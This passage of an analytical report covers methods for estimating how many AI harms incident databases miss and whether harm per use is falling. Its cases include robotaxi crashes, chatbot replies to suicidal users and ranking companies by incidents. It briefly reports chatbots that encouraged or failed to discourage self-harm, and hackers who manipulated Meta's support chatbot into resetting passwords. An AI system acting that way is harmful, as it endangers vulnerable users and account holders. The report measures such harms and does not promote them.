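The project's staff record who reported each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four lists: intergovernmental bodies such as the UN, governments, non-governmental organisations, and the media. For example, an incident reported by a rescue group and a news agency went on the non-governmental and media lists. They expected the lists to be linked because journalists often use government press releases, so they chose a latent-class model. They also let the mix of hidden groups differ between the summer and winter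 of each year.

The model estimated with 95 per cent probability that the true number of deadly incidents was between 2,170 and 2,952, so the database had recorded between 53 and 72 per cent of them. It estimated the number of deaths at between 31,922 and 41,413. Incidents with few deaths had slightly more than a 60 per cent chance of being recorded, compared with about 75 per cent for large ones.

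Zens and Sigman ran the analysis with three, four and five lists and with different ways of dividing up the years. Most results were close to the main estimate. A simpler model that ignored links between the lists tended to give lower figures, as expected if the lists favoured the same incidents. These checks are reassuring about the choices they varied, but Zens and Sigman acknowledge that the method still relies on assumptions nobody can test.

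Another weakness is that all four lists came through one team. If its staff stopped noting sources after the first one or two, the overlaps between lists would look too small. Zens and Sigman expect this to make their estimate of missing incidents too low, although a smaller overlap raises the estimate in the simple two-list formula.

Someone could try the same method with AIID, whose reports include court filings, academic articles and social media posts as well as news, but the result would be much less trustworthy. A death at sea is a fairly clear event, and even the small shipwrecks had a better than even chance of being recorded, whereas an AI harm has almost no chance if the victim never learns that AI was involved. The method might work reasonably well for court filings with invented citations, which judges often document, but not for biased credit scores.

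### Surveys of people who may have been harmed

A survey of randomly chosen people can find harms that no journalist covered. Researchers can estimate the total by multiplying the share of respondents who report a harm by the population, then calculate what fraction of that total the database holds. For the estimate to work, respondents have to know that AI was involved, and the survey has to limit the usual memory errors.

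Rare harms are especially hard to measure with surveys. Suppose one adult in 10,000 lost money to a cloned voice last year. A survey of 5,000 adults would include, on average, half a victim. If just one respondent in 1,000 wrongly reported such a loss, perhaps after misreading the question, the survey would record five false cases and overstate the harm about elevenfold.

Surveys can also show what share of victims complain, which researchers can use to estimate the total number of victims from official complaints. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for deepfake investment scams in the United States. They cite research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation.

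In 2025, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying by 20 gives 1.24 million victims, while AIID had 21 matching entries. But only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned AI, which gives 88,000 victims by the same multiplication. The estimate therefore varies about fourteenfold depending on how many of the scams used AI.

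The multiplier is also doubtful. The surveys predate most deepfake scams, and people who lose their savings may be more likely to complain than people who lose $50 on a fake diet pill. Mengesha and colleagues had low confidence in these estimates and did not use them to judge whether the scams were becoming more successful.

### Audits of a random sample

An audit avoids the problem of linked lists because the auditor chooses cases at random, so a case that journalists have ignored is as likely to be sampled as a famous one.

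Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, worked out how to combine such a sample with an existing, unrepresentative list. They wanted to know how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had seen their cancer return. Hospitals had already reported some recurrences, though not always correctly. Trained staff read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients to find recurrences that the hospitals had missed and to check those they had reported. The estimate is:

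**N = c × L + a / s**

- L is the number of cases on the existing list.
- c is the share of listed cases that turn out to be real when auditors check them.
- a is the number of cases in the sample that were missing from the list.
- s is the fraction of the population in the sample.

In an invented AI example, a regulator knows of 2,000 employers that use a hiring program, and complaints suggest that it has wrongly rejected applicants at 50 of them. Auditors pick 200 employers at random, a tenth of the total. Five are among the 50, and the auditors confirm the problem at four of these. They also find it at 12 employers that nobody had complained about. The estimated number of affected employers is therefore 40 with complaints (0.8 × 50) plus 120 without (12 / 0.1), or 160 in total. Complaints had identified about 25 per cent of them.

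The estimate is still rough. It could be off by about 65 in either direction because of which employers the auditors happened to pick, and they checked only five of the listed cases. But a larger sample would reduce this kind of error, while collecting more news articles would not reveal harms that never make the news.

The audit requires a complete list of employers to sample from, and auditors who can get access to the files and recognise the harm. For most AI systems, no public list of deployments exists. Researchers have made a start with facial recognition. A study that Mengesha and colleagues cite looked at 268 American cities and found that 54 (20 per cent) used the technology by 2020. To estimate wrongful arrests, auditors would then have to sample arrests that followed a face match and check each one, which would require the police to open their records.

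Testing a system directly is easier but is narrower in scope. For example, the Stanford test of speech recognition software measured error rates but did not sample the places where people used the software, so it can't show how many people the errors harmed.

### Figures from the companies that run the systems

The company that runs an AI system may be able to count harms that outsiders cannot see. In October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often its models gave undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind.

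Mengesha and colleagues used these figures to estimate that there were about 4 million harmful chatbot conversations in the United States in 2025. They first estimated how many Americans used any major chatbot each week, which reached about 243 million by December 2025. They then applied the 0.15 per cent to each week, which gave about 12 million relevant conversations for the year. Finally, they assumed that chatbots gave undesired replies in 60 per cent of these conversations up to July, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that.

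AIID had 12 matching entries for the year, or about one for every 330,000 harmful conversations. Most of the 4 million conversations may not have led to physical harm, so this ratio isn't the share of injuries that AIID recorded. Also, only six of the entries describe individual cases, while three describe safety tests and three describe general patterns.

The estimate assumes that OpenAI's users and models are typical. But OpenAI's share of chatbot use fell from about 80 to 60 per cent over 2024 and 2025, so the assumption applied to more and more people using other companies' products. Mengesha and colleagues judged that the estimate of 4 million could be out by a factor of two, giving a range of 2 to 8 million.

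OpenAI also defined what an undesired reply was and graded its own models. It warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures. An independent audit of a random sample of conversations would make the estimate much more convincing.

### When to give only a minimum, or no estimate

In the example with 2,000 incidents, the two lists together had 380 different ones, so a researcher can correctly say that at least 380 incidents happened. The researcher can also fairly estimate that about 500 newsworthy incidents happened, if there is good reason to think the lists are independent for that group. As an estimate of all incidents, 500 is far too low. When all the available lists rely on the same kind of news, a record-keeper should publish the minimum and leave the total blank.

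Even a minimum estimate needs to be checked by hand. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search AIID for Americans wrongfully arrested after a false face match, and estimated between 15 and 71 for 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases that year and ten in total up to then. One vague article about several arrests could account for much of the difference, so someone should read the matching entries before publishing 15 as a minimum.

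Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or when experts can't agree on a range. Under this rule, they give none for wrongful arrests. A few cases are documented each year, while seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023. State and local police run most searches, but nobody has a full count of theirs, and nobody knows what share of searches leads to a wrongful arrest.

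Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not support an estimate for AI-assisted data breaches, even though they had two years of figures from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, the organisations supplying the data changed from year to year, and none of the figures separated AI-assisted attacks from others.

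A record-keeper who cannot estimate how many incidents are missing should write "no estimate" in the table rather than zero, and state what information would make an estimate possible. For wrongful arrests, that would be the number of arrests that followed a facial recognition match and the results of checking a random sample of them.

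## Telling more harm from more use

To tell whether a rising count reflects more use or more dangerous systems, a record-keeper has to estimate use separately and compare its growth with the growth in harm. Mengesha and colleagues developed a general method for doing this with public data from two periods, usually consecutive years. They applied it to five kinds of harm and reached a conclusion on two, crashes of automated vehicles and chatbot replies about self-harm. In both cases, they found that total harm rose from 2024 to 2025 while harm per use fell. The evidence that harm per use fell is weaker than their published confidence figures suggest.

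### How the method works

The analyst starts with a question of the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The initials spell SORT. This is how the chatbot question breaks down:

| Part | Meaning | Chatbot question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between American users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
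| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The observation period | A calendar year |

Small changes in a question's wording can change its answer. If the risk event were a death instead of a poor reply, harm in 2025 would amount to a handful of known cases instead of millions of conversations. A question can also be too narrow to answer. If it covered only teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, a search of an incident database would find few full matches and many near ones, such as adults who died in similar circumstances. Mengesha and colleagues treat that pattern as a sign to broaden the question.

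The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for each period, using the best evidence available:

| Grade | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range |
| 4 | Give no estimate |

A comparison of harm with exposure is only as reliable as its least reliable estimate. If the harm estimate is grade 1 and the exposure estimate is grade 2, the comparison is grade 2, the lower confidence grade. Incident databases mostly give a minimum estimate of harm.

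The directions of exposure and the harm rate then place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

If the evidence can't establish both directions, the question is "unclassifiable". The names are easy to misread. Total harm can grow quickly in the "mitigating" cell, even though the name suggests that harm is shrinking.

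#### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each comparison depends on four estimates, harm and exposure in each of the two periods. For each one, the analyst picks an uncertainty factor, u, such that the true value has a 95 per cent chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. An estimate of 100 with a u of 2 has a range of 50 to 200. Software then draws thousands of random values for all four quantities from log-normal distributions with these ranges. For each draw it calculates:

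**exposure trend = ln(E₂ / E₁)**

**harm rate trend = ln(H₂ / H₁) − ln(E₂ / E₁)**

- H₁ and H₂ are total harm in the first and second periods.
- E₁ and E₂ are exposure in the first and second periods.
- ln is the natural logarithm, so a trend is positive if the quantity rose and negative if it fell.

A trend between −0.05 and 0.05 (a change of up to about 5 per cent in either direction) counts as flat. Any draw with a flat trend is unclassifiable.

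Finally, the software makes an adjustment that greatly affects the published percentages. For each of the two trends, it takes the difference between the share of draws that rise and the share that fall, then multiplies the two differences. The product is the total weight shared by the four trajectories, and the rest is labelled "unclassifiable". In a recalculation of the chatbot case from its published inputs, exposure rises in almost every draw, while the harm rate falls in about 82 per cent of draws, rises in 14 per cent and is flat in 4 per cent. The trajectories therefore share about 69 per cent (82 minus 14, before rounding), with roughly 59 per cent for mitigating and 10 per cent for escalating. The remaining 31 per cent is unclassifiable, but this is not the chance that nothing changed, because the harm rate is flat in only 4 per cent of draws.

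The method has no formula for choosing u, and Mengesha and colleagues describe their own factors as rough. The final percentages therefore depend on the analyst's judgement about the data and can't be used to correct it.

### Automated vehicles

The vehicle question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occurred per million miles of automated driving on American public roads. The evidence on harm is grade 1 and consists of mandatory crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025.

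Estimates of exposure are much rougher, because companies don't have to report mileage. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association reported that its members had driven over 145 million miles in total by May 2025. From this and the association's earlier totals, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that automated vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024. For 2025, they started with Waymo, the largest operator, which had driven about 170 million miles in total by December. They scaled this up to about 300 million miles for the whole industry, then subtracted the miles from earlier years, which left about 187 million.

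| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 |
| Miles (millions) | 57 | 187 | 3.3 |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | 0.58 |

The weakest step is the scaling, which averages Waymo's share of industry miles (49 per cent) and its share of crash reports (68 per cent). The two shares would be equal only if all companies' vehicles crashed equally often. But the rate of reports per million miles falls with either figure. The 49 per cent share implies about 234 million miles in 2025 and a rate of 4.4, while the 68 per cent share implies about 137 million miles and a rate of 7.5. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* gives a later industry total of 360 million miles, which is also compatible with about 300 million at the end of 2025.

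With an uncertainty factor of 1.5 for mileage and 1.1 for crash reports, the software assigned 91 per cent to mitigating, 2 per cent to escalating and 7 per cent to unclassifiable.

#### The change in reporting rules in June 2025

Because NHTSA changed the reporting rules in the middle of 2025, the crash counts for the two years probably aren't comparable to within about 10 per cent, although the factor of 1.1 implies that they are. Mengesha and colleagues cite only the 2023 version of the rules.

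Before 16 June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any amount of property damage. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), they still have to report every crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. But if the only result is damage of $1,000 or less, they must report the crash only if the automated vehicle was the sole vehicle involved or was the one that struck something. When a human driver gently bumps a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the robotaxi's operator may no longer have to report it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many such crashes because they rarely help it find defects.

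The new rules therefore lower the 2025 count even if vehicles crash as often as before. Waymo (2025) decided that its property-damage counts from before and after the change were not directly comparable, and stopped comparing them with human drivers' crashes. NHTSA keeps the reports from the two periods in separate files.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, give an idea of how many reports the change could remove. They studied reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, all under the old rules. After removing repeats and unsuitable cases, they had 736 crashes and judged 78 per cent of them too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. In 528 of the 736 (72 per cent), the crash was that minor and the automated vehicle was not the striking vehicle. Some of the 528 would still be reportable today, because a light knock can break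 an expensive sensor or because a pedestrian was involved. The new rules therefore probably remove less than 72 per cent of reports, but the share could still be large.

Driving grew quickly during 2025, so suppose that two-thirds of that year's crashes happened after the change. The table shows what the 2025 rate would have been under the old rules.

| Share of later reports that the new rules removed | 2025 reports under the old rules | Reports per million miles | Change from 2024 |
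|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,021 | 5.4 | −42% |
| 30% | 1,276 | 6.8 | −28% |
| 50% | 1,532 | 8.2 | −13% |
| 63% | 1,760 | 9.4 | None |

The rule change would have to remove nearly two-thirds of later reports to explain the entire fall. That seems unlikely but possible, and a smaller cut could explain much of the fall. The rate probably fell, but 91 per cent confidence is too high.

The new rules also ended most double reporting of the same crash by different companies, but this probably matters less. Teoh and colleagues had 362 usable crashes for 2024. If they excluded the usual share of that year's incidents, the 537 reports covered about 480 separate incidents, so duplicates were a small share.

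A fairer test would compare January to mid-June in both years, when the old rules still applied. Another would count only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which Waymo doesn't expect the amendment to affect. Existing figures don't quite allow either comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police fell from 1.75 per million driverless miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Both years were before the rule change, but the rates are based on 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's published rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles combines all its driverless miles up to December 2025, so it can't show whether 2025 was safer than 2024.

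### Chatbots and self-harm

The chatbot estimates have grade 2 evidence throughout:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor replies (millions of conversations) | 2.4 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Relevant conversations (millions) | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Share with poor replies | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Mengesha and colleagues print the last division as 3/1.7, which is about 1.8 and would mean that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation. The correct division is 1.7/3, which matches their conclusion that the rate fell by almost half. The software's results were 58.6 per cent mitigating, 9.8 per cent escalating and 31.6 per cent unclassifiable.

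#### How much depends on OpenAI

OpenAI supplied the two most important figures, the share of users with relevant conversations and the share of poor replies, but only the share of poor replies affects the harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated harm by multiplying their estimate of conversations by the share of poor replies, so the number of conversations cancelled out when they divided harm by conversations to get the rate. If the true share of users were 0.3 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent, the totals in the first two rows would double, but the bottom row would stay the same.

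The fall from 60 to 33 per cent therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, in which the share of poor replies dropped from about 60 per cent in July 2025 to 8 per cent by October. User numbers affect the yearly average only by changing how many conversations took place before and after each improvement.

These percentages have several weaknesses. OpenAI measured them on "challenging" conversations, so chatbots probably did better in ordinary ones, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million could be too high. The company gave no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60 per cent for early 2024 is an assumption. Replies also tend to get worse in long conversations, especially with older models, and users don't always choose the default model.

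Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. Suppose they handled 35 per cent of the relevant conversations in 2025 and still replied poorly in 60 per cent of them. The overall rate would then be 43 per cent instead of 33, which is still well below 60. The conclusion is therefore fairly secure even if other companies' chatbots did not improve. It is much less secure if OpenAI graded its newer models more generously than its older ones.

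The yearly totals also don't show that harm fell in late 2025. If the number of users grew steadily between the known dates, the same inputs give about 130,000 poor conversations in January 2024 and more than 600,000 in July 2025. By December 2025 the estimate was back to about 130,000, although about seven times as many Americans were using chatbots each week as in January 2024. The yearly figures alone would suggest that total harm was still growing, when on these estimates it had fallen by about four-fifths since the summer. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a period, but quarterly estimates would have shown this one.

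#### Two entries that added 10,000 harms

The minimum number of harmful conversations from AIID jumped from 2 in 2024 to 10,014 in 2025 because of how Mengesha and colleagues count. Their software uses a language model to check whether each entry matches the question and estimate how many harms it represents, then adds up the estimates. An entry about one person's suicide adds one, but an entry about a pattern across a platform can add thousands. The large addition came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users and the other about a study of chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide and self-harm.

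The entry about OpenAI shouldn't add thousands of harms, because it describes exposure, meaning opportunities for harm. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, the chatbot could give a harmful reply, but it may have replied well.

The minimum and the main estimate both rose, which Mengesha and colleagues find reassuring, but the two are not independent evidence because much of both rests on the same OpenAI disclosure. Under their written procedure, they should also abstain from claiming a trend in the minimum if either period has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had two.

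They compared the language model's choices with those of human readers. Average kappa on whether a chatbot entry matched the question was 0.81 between the model and a person and 0.68 between two people. This is encouraging, though it comes from only four readers and one run of the model. They published no agreement figures for the number of harms per entry, which the 10,000 is based on.

The minimum had no effect on the verdict. The software uses it to rule out draws in which harm is lower than the recorded number, and even 10,014 is far below 4 million.

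### Facial recognition, where the method gives no answer

The third question is how many Americans were wrongly arrested by state or local police because of a false face match. It was meant to compare 2024 with 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues give counts for 2022 and 2024.

AIID had six matching entries for each of those years, but the language model's estimate rose from six wrongful arrests to between 15 and 71. The apparent rise therefore comes entirely from the model's estimates of how many people each entry covered. The American Civil Liberties Union documented no rise, with two cases in each year from 2022 to 2024. Both sources probably miss many cases, and Mengesha and colleagues sensibly decline to estimate a trend from them.

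Exposure is nearly as uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues had no count of arrests that followed a face match, so they used the share of places whose police have the technology. The latest survey of that share dates from 2020, so they extended the earlier trend in three ways: a straight line through all the data, a straight line through the last two surveys, and exponential growth of 16 per cent a year. This gave estimates of 27 per cent of places in 2024 (range 20 to 41) and 32 per cent in 2025 (range 25 to 56).

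Even a perfectly accurate adoption figure could miss most of the growth in use, because a police force that doubles its searches counts the same as before. Mengesha and colleagues cite a report that police searches on one commercial service doubled between 2023 and 2024, while their own estimate of adoption rose only from 25 to 27 per cent.

They call the question unclassifiable, and do the same for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and for deepfake investment scams. Crime is especially hard for this method because criminals don't report their failed attempts. If twice as many people lose money to deepfake scams, the scams may have become more convincing, or criminals may have sent twice as many. Dividing the number of victims by the number of Americans who use the internet wouldn't help, because the number of users has hardly changed since 2023, so the rate would just follow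 the number of victims.

### When reporting bias changes

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a comparison over time can be more trustworthy than the figures it uses, because a stable bias cancels out. If a source captures 10 per cent of incidents in both years, its totals are far too low, but their ratio is correct. In general:

**recorded change in rate = true change in rate × change in capture probability**

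Each change here is the second year's value divided by the first year's. The bias cancels only if the capture probability is the same in both years, which makes the last term 1.

Suppose instead that capture probability halved between 2024 and 2025. In the vehicle case, the 1,021 reports would then be equivalent to 2,042 under the conditions of 2024:

| | 2024 | 2025, stable capture | 2025, capture halved |
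|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on the 2024 basis | 537 | 1,021 | 2,042 |
| Miles (millions) | 57 | 187 | 187 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | 10.9 |

The 42 per cent fall becomes a rise of about 16 per cent. Repeating the calculation with the new figures and the same uncertainty factors gives about 63 per cent for unclassifiable, 26 per cent for escalating and 11 per cent for mitigating. The chatbot result would also change direction if OpenAI's grading had caught half the share of poor replies in 2025 that it caught in 2024, because the true rate would then have risen from 60 to 67 per cent.

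The published uncertainty factors don't cover this problem well. They assume each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but a loss of coverage biases the later year's figure in one direction. Widening the range would lower the confidence in "mitigating" but wouldn't correct the central estimate.

The assumption of a stable bias is more reasonable for some sources than for others. Legal reporting rules usually stay fixed for years, and when they change, a public notice gives the date, so an analyst can split the data there, as NHTSA does. News coverage can drift without notice as journalists lose interest in a familiar failure or editors clear a backlog, so the assumption is hard to defend for a trend based only on AIID or the OECD's monitor.

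An analyst can publish the break-even point, which is the fall in capture probability that would change the conclusion. That fall is about 42 per cent for vehicles and 44 per cent for chatbots. Readers who know the sources can then judge whether a fall of that size is plausible.

### The insurance study's index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an insurance study, reports a much larger fall in the ratio of incidents to use. For generative and other frontier AI, it compares an index of incidents with an index of use, both set to 1 in 2023.

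The incident index averages four series:

- AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI
- lawsuits over such systems
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and on reports to an American child protection centre
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on reports to the same centre

The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which gets double weight.

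By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3. Incidents grew by roughly 100 per cent a year and use by roughly 350 per cent, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80 per cent.

The study recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two of the series each time, and the ratio fell in 44 of those calculations. The exception left out both AIID and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own figures remained, and most of those had no usable data for 2023. These tests show that no single series produced the result, but they can't rule out a bias that several series share.

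The study discusses two ways public attention could bias AIID. Extra reports when interest in AI surges would hide some of the improvement, while thinner coverage of routine failures would exaggerate it. The study suggests that the second bias is probably much larger, but it doesn't adjust its figures for either one.

This index has a larger margin for error than the vehicle and chatbot estimates. If capture probability had halved since 2023 in all four series, the ratio would still have fallen by about 60 per cent. Capture probability would have to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level to account for the whole fall.

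A more basic weakness of the index is that the incidents it counts don't correspond to the use it measures. An account that Anthropic bans may have harmed nobody, and banning it may have prevented harm. Business spending grew 25-fold, while most of the incidents involved consumers. The only comparison within a single company is between OpenAI's moderation figures and ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025 the moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12 per cent, whereas the overall index fell by an average of more than 50 per cent a year. OpenAI may have become better at detecting misuse, which would hide some improvement, but the gap suggests that much of the 80 per cent fall comes from comparing unlike things. The study claims only that use is growing substantially faster than incidents, and the evidence supports that.

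### Why total harm can grow while the rate falls

Total harm is exposure times the harm rate, so it grew about 1.9-fold for vehicles (3.3 × 0.58) and 1.7-fold for chatbots (3 × 0.56). When use triples, the rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep total harm constant.

Robotaxi crash reports will probably keep rising as the vehicles drive more miles. NHTSA expects companies to report about 5,425 crashes of automated vehicles a year over the next three years, roughly five times the 2025 total. At the 2025 rate of 5.4 reported crashes per million miles, that would take about a billion miles of driving a year. A newspaper could then accurately report a fivefold increase in crashes even though the crash rate per mile had not changed.

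The rate of harm per use is more useful to someone deciding whether to get into a robotaxi, while a crisis helpline planning for next year needs the total number of harms.

Neither figure shows whether people are better off overall, because AI systems replace other things that also cause harm. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes. If robotaxis replaced human drivers for a million miles at these rates, there would be about one more robotaxi crash but nearly three fewer crashes in total.

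The benefit shrinks if robotaxis add traffic, for example by driving empty between passengers. At those rates, about a third of robotaxi miles would have to replace human driving for total crashes to fall. Chatbots have no comparable benchmark, because nobody has measured how the people in those 12 million conversations would have fared if they had turned to a friend, a search engine or no one instead.

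## Comparing companies over several years

A regulator or a large customer may want to know whether one company's AI systems do more harm than another's, and whether either is improving. Comparing companies requires the same corrections for use and coverage as comparing years, plus a rule for assigning each incident to a company.

### Choosing the companies in advance

If a researcher picks companies because they had many incidents last year, most of them will probably seem to improve, because some were partly unlucky and bad luck tends not to repeat. Choosing companies by something other than harm is safer, such as the ten chatbots with the most users on a given date. Before collecting any data, the researcher should also write down which harms to count, which sources to use and how long to search for each company. Otherwise, they may search more thoroughly for incidents at whichever company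 is already in the news. One workable rule is to run the same searches for every company each month, in the main languages of its users, and read the first 50 results.

Companies should stay in the comparison even if they close. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises the insurer-funded institute's own study, by Teoh and colleagues. It counts 159 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 89, Cruise 50 and all other companies 20. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. If a researcher dropped Cruise because it no longer operates, Waymo's share of these crashes would rise from 56 to 82 per cent without any change in how its cars drove.

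Companies also change names and owners. Richards and colleagues used a list of 16 large technology companies that had separate entries for Alphabet, Google and YouTube, and for Meta and Facebook. This didn't matter for their question, which was whether an incident involved any company on the list, but ranking companies by name would have split Alphabet's total across three entries.

When companies merge, the best rule for assigning incidents depends on the research question. In their study of securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues assign a brand or subsidiary to whoever owned it on the date of the incident. This makes sense for deciding who was responsible, but it can distort a trend. If a company with 40 incidents a year buys one with 20, its total rises to 60 even if neither business has become more dangerous. A researcher can avoid this by also publishing a version that combines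 the two companies in every year, including those before the merger.

### Which company an incident belongs to

AIID's editors list a developer and a deployer for each incident. The developer is whoever produced "either the parts or the whole" of the system, and the deployer is whoever is responsible for it in real-world use. Richards and colleagues found that the two were the same in almost 45 per cent of incidents. They differed in the rest, so a company's total can depend on which role the researcher counts.

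Allmendinger and colleagues use the EU AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops a system and offers it under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer. When they report results by company, they assign each incident to its deployers, or to its providers if they identify no deployer. The table applies three rules to five incidents from the databases.

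| Incident | Count providers | Count deployers | Deployers first, otherwise providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-prediction software had high error rates | Epic Systems | University of Michigan Hospital | University of Michigan Hospital |
| Scheduling software allegedly cost Starbucks workers stable hours | Kronos | Starbucks | Starbucks |
| A warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers | Unknown | Amazon | Amazon |
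| A Tesla reportedly using driver assistance killed a pedestrian in Vallejo, California | Tesla | Nobody, if the driver was on a private trip | Tesla |
| Hackers took over Instagram accounts through a support chatbot | Meta | Meta | Meta |

A researcher who counts incidents by provider will find one for Tesla and none for Amazon, while counting by deployer reverses those numbers. The AI Incident Database lists "Motorists" as the deployer in the Vallejo crash, so a ranking based only on its deployer field would leave Tesla out.

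In the Instagram case in the table, hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot in April 2026 to reset passwords and link existing accounts to new email addresses. AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, but Allmendinger and colleagues count only Meta, because Meta ran the chatbot and the hackers exploited it. This seems right, since calling the hackers deployers would make Meta look less responsible for a weakness in its own product.

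#### Component suppliers

Many products run on another company's AI model. The AI Incident Database's definition of a developer includes whoever made "the parts", so it lists both OpenAI and the healthcare firm Nabla as developers in an incident about GPT-3's poor performance on medical tasks. Under their main rule, Allmendinger and colleagues don't count a company as involved if it supplied only a component. When they included component suppliers, they gained 53 incidents, including 11 for Alphabet, 10 for Meta, 7 for Amazon and 6 for the chipmaker NVIDIA.

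That is a small change for Amazon, which already had 150. The effect could be much larger for OpenAI, whose models many other companies use in their products, but the study covers only companies that file with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. A ranking that includes OpenAI should therefore show totals with and without component suppliers.

#### Sharing one incident between several companies

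In one incident, five companies' speech recognition software made more errors for Black speakers. That incident could add either one or one-fifth to each company's total. In their company results, Allmendinger and colleagues split each incident equally among the companies involved, so that it counts once overall.

Splitting each incident equally among the companies involved can reverse a ranking. Suppose company A has 10 incidents of its own and company B has 20, each shared with three other companies. Counting every involvement puts B ahead 20 to 10, but splitting puts A ahead 10 to 5. The full count better shows how often a company's systems are involved in harm, while the split count is better for dividing up a total. Neither measures blame, because both count a minor partner the same as the company that made the mistake. If Allmendinger and colleagues had accepted AIID's list of deployers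 in the Instagram case, half of that incident would have been assigned to the hackers.

Rankings by deployer also depend on the label that the study's two language models agreed on least, with a kappa as low as 0.66. If two companies are only a few incidents apart, a person should check those cases before anyone publishes a claim that one company is worse.

### Why raw league tables mislead

Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 per cent of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. That is about 1,445 incidents, or 16 per cent of their full list of 9,001. The 76 per cent is so high partly because most of the unmatched incidents involve no company that files with the regulator.

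In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI accounts for 14 per cent of the incidents linked to the ten most frequently reported developers, the largest share, and Meta is second with 10 per cent. Almost half of all reported incidents have an unknown developer, and identifying these developers might well change the order. Richards and colleagues found that deepfakes made up 80 per cent of the incidents in which both developer and deployer were unknown, so companies that make image and voice generators probably benefit most from the missing identifications.

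The effects of a company's size and fame on its incident count can multiply. Imagine two chatbots that each cause 10 harms per million users. One has 100 million users, and databases record 10 per cent of its harms, which makes 100 incidents. The other has 10 million users and is little known, so databases record only 2 per cent of its harms, which makes 2 incidents. The first has 50 times as many recorded incidents, although both are equally dangerous to each user. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that relying on the media leads databases to over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

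Companies' AI systems also differ in how they are used. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) aims to warn organisations about past failures relevant to their own systems, and it describes matching by vendor name as the least reliable approach. A widely used model accumulates incidents from many unrelated applications. Comparing two companies' hiring tools is therefore much more informative than comparing everything they sell.

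#### Comparing changes

Some of these distortions cancel out if the researcher compares how fast each company's recorded harm rate changes:

**relative change = (A₂ / A₁) ÷ (B₂ / B₁)**

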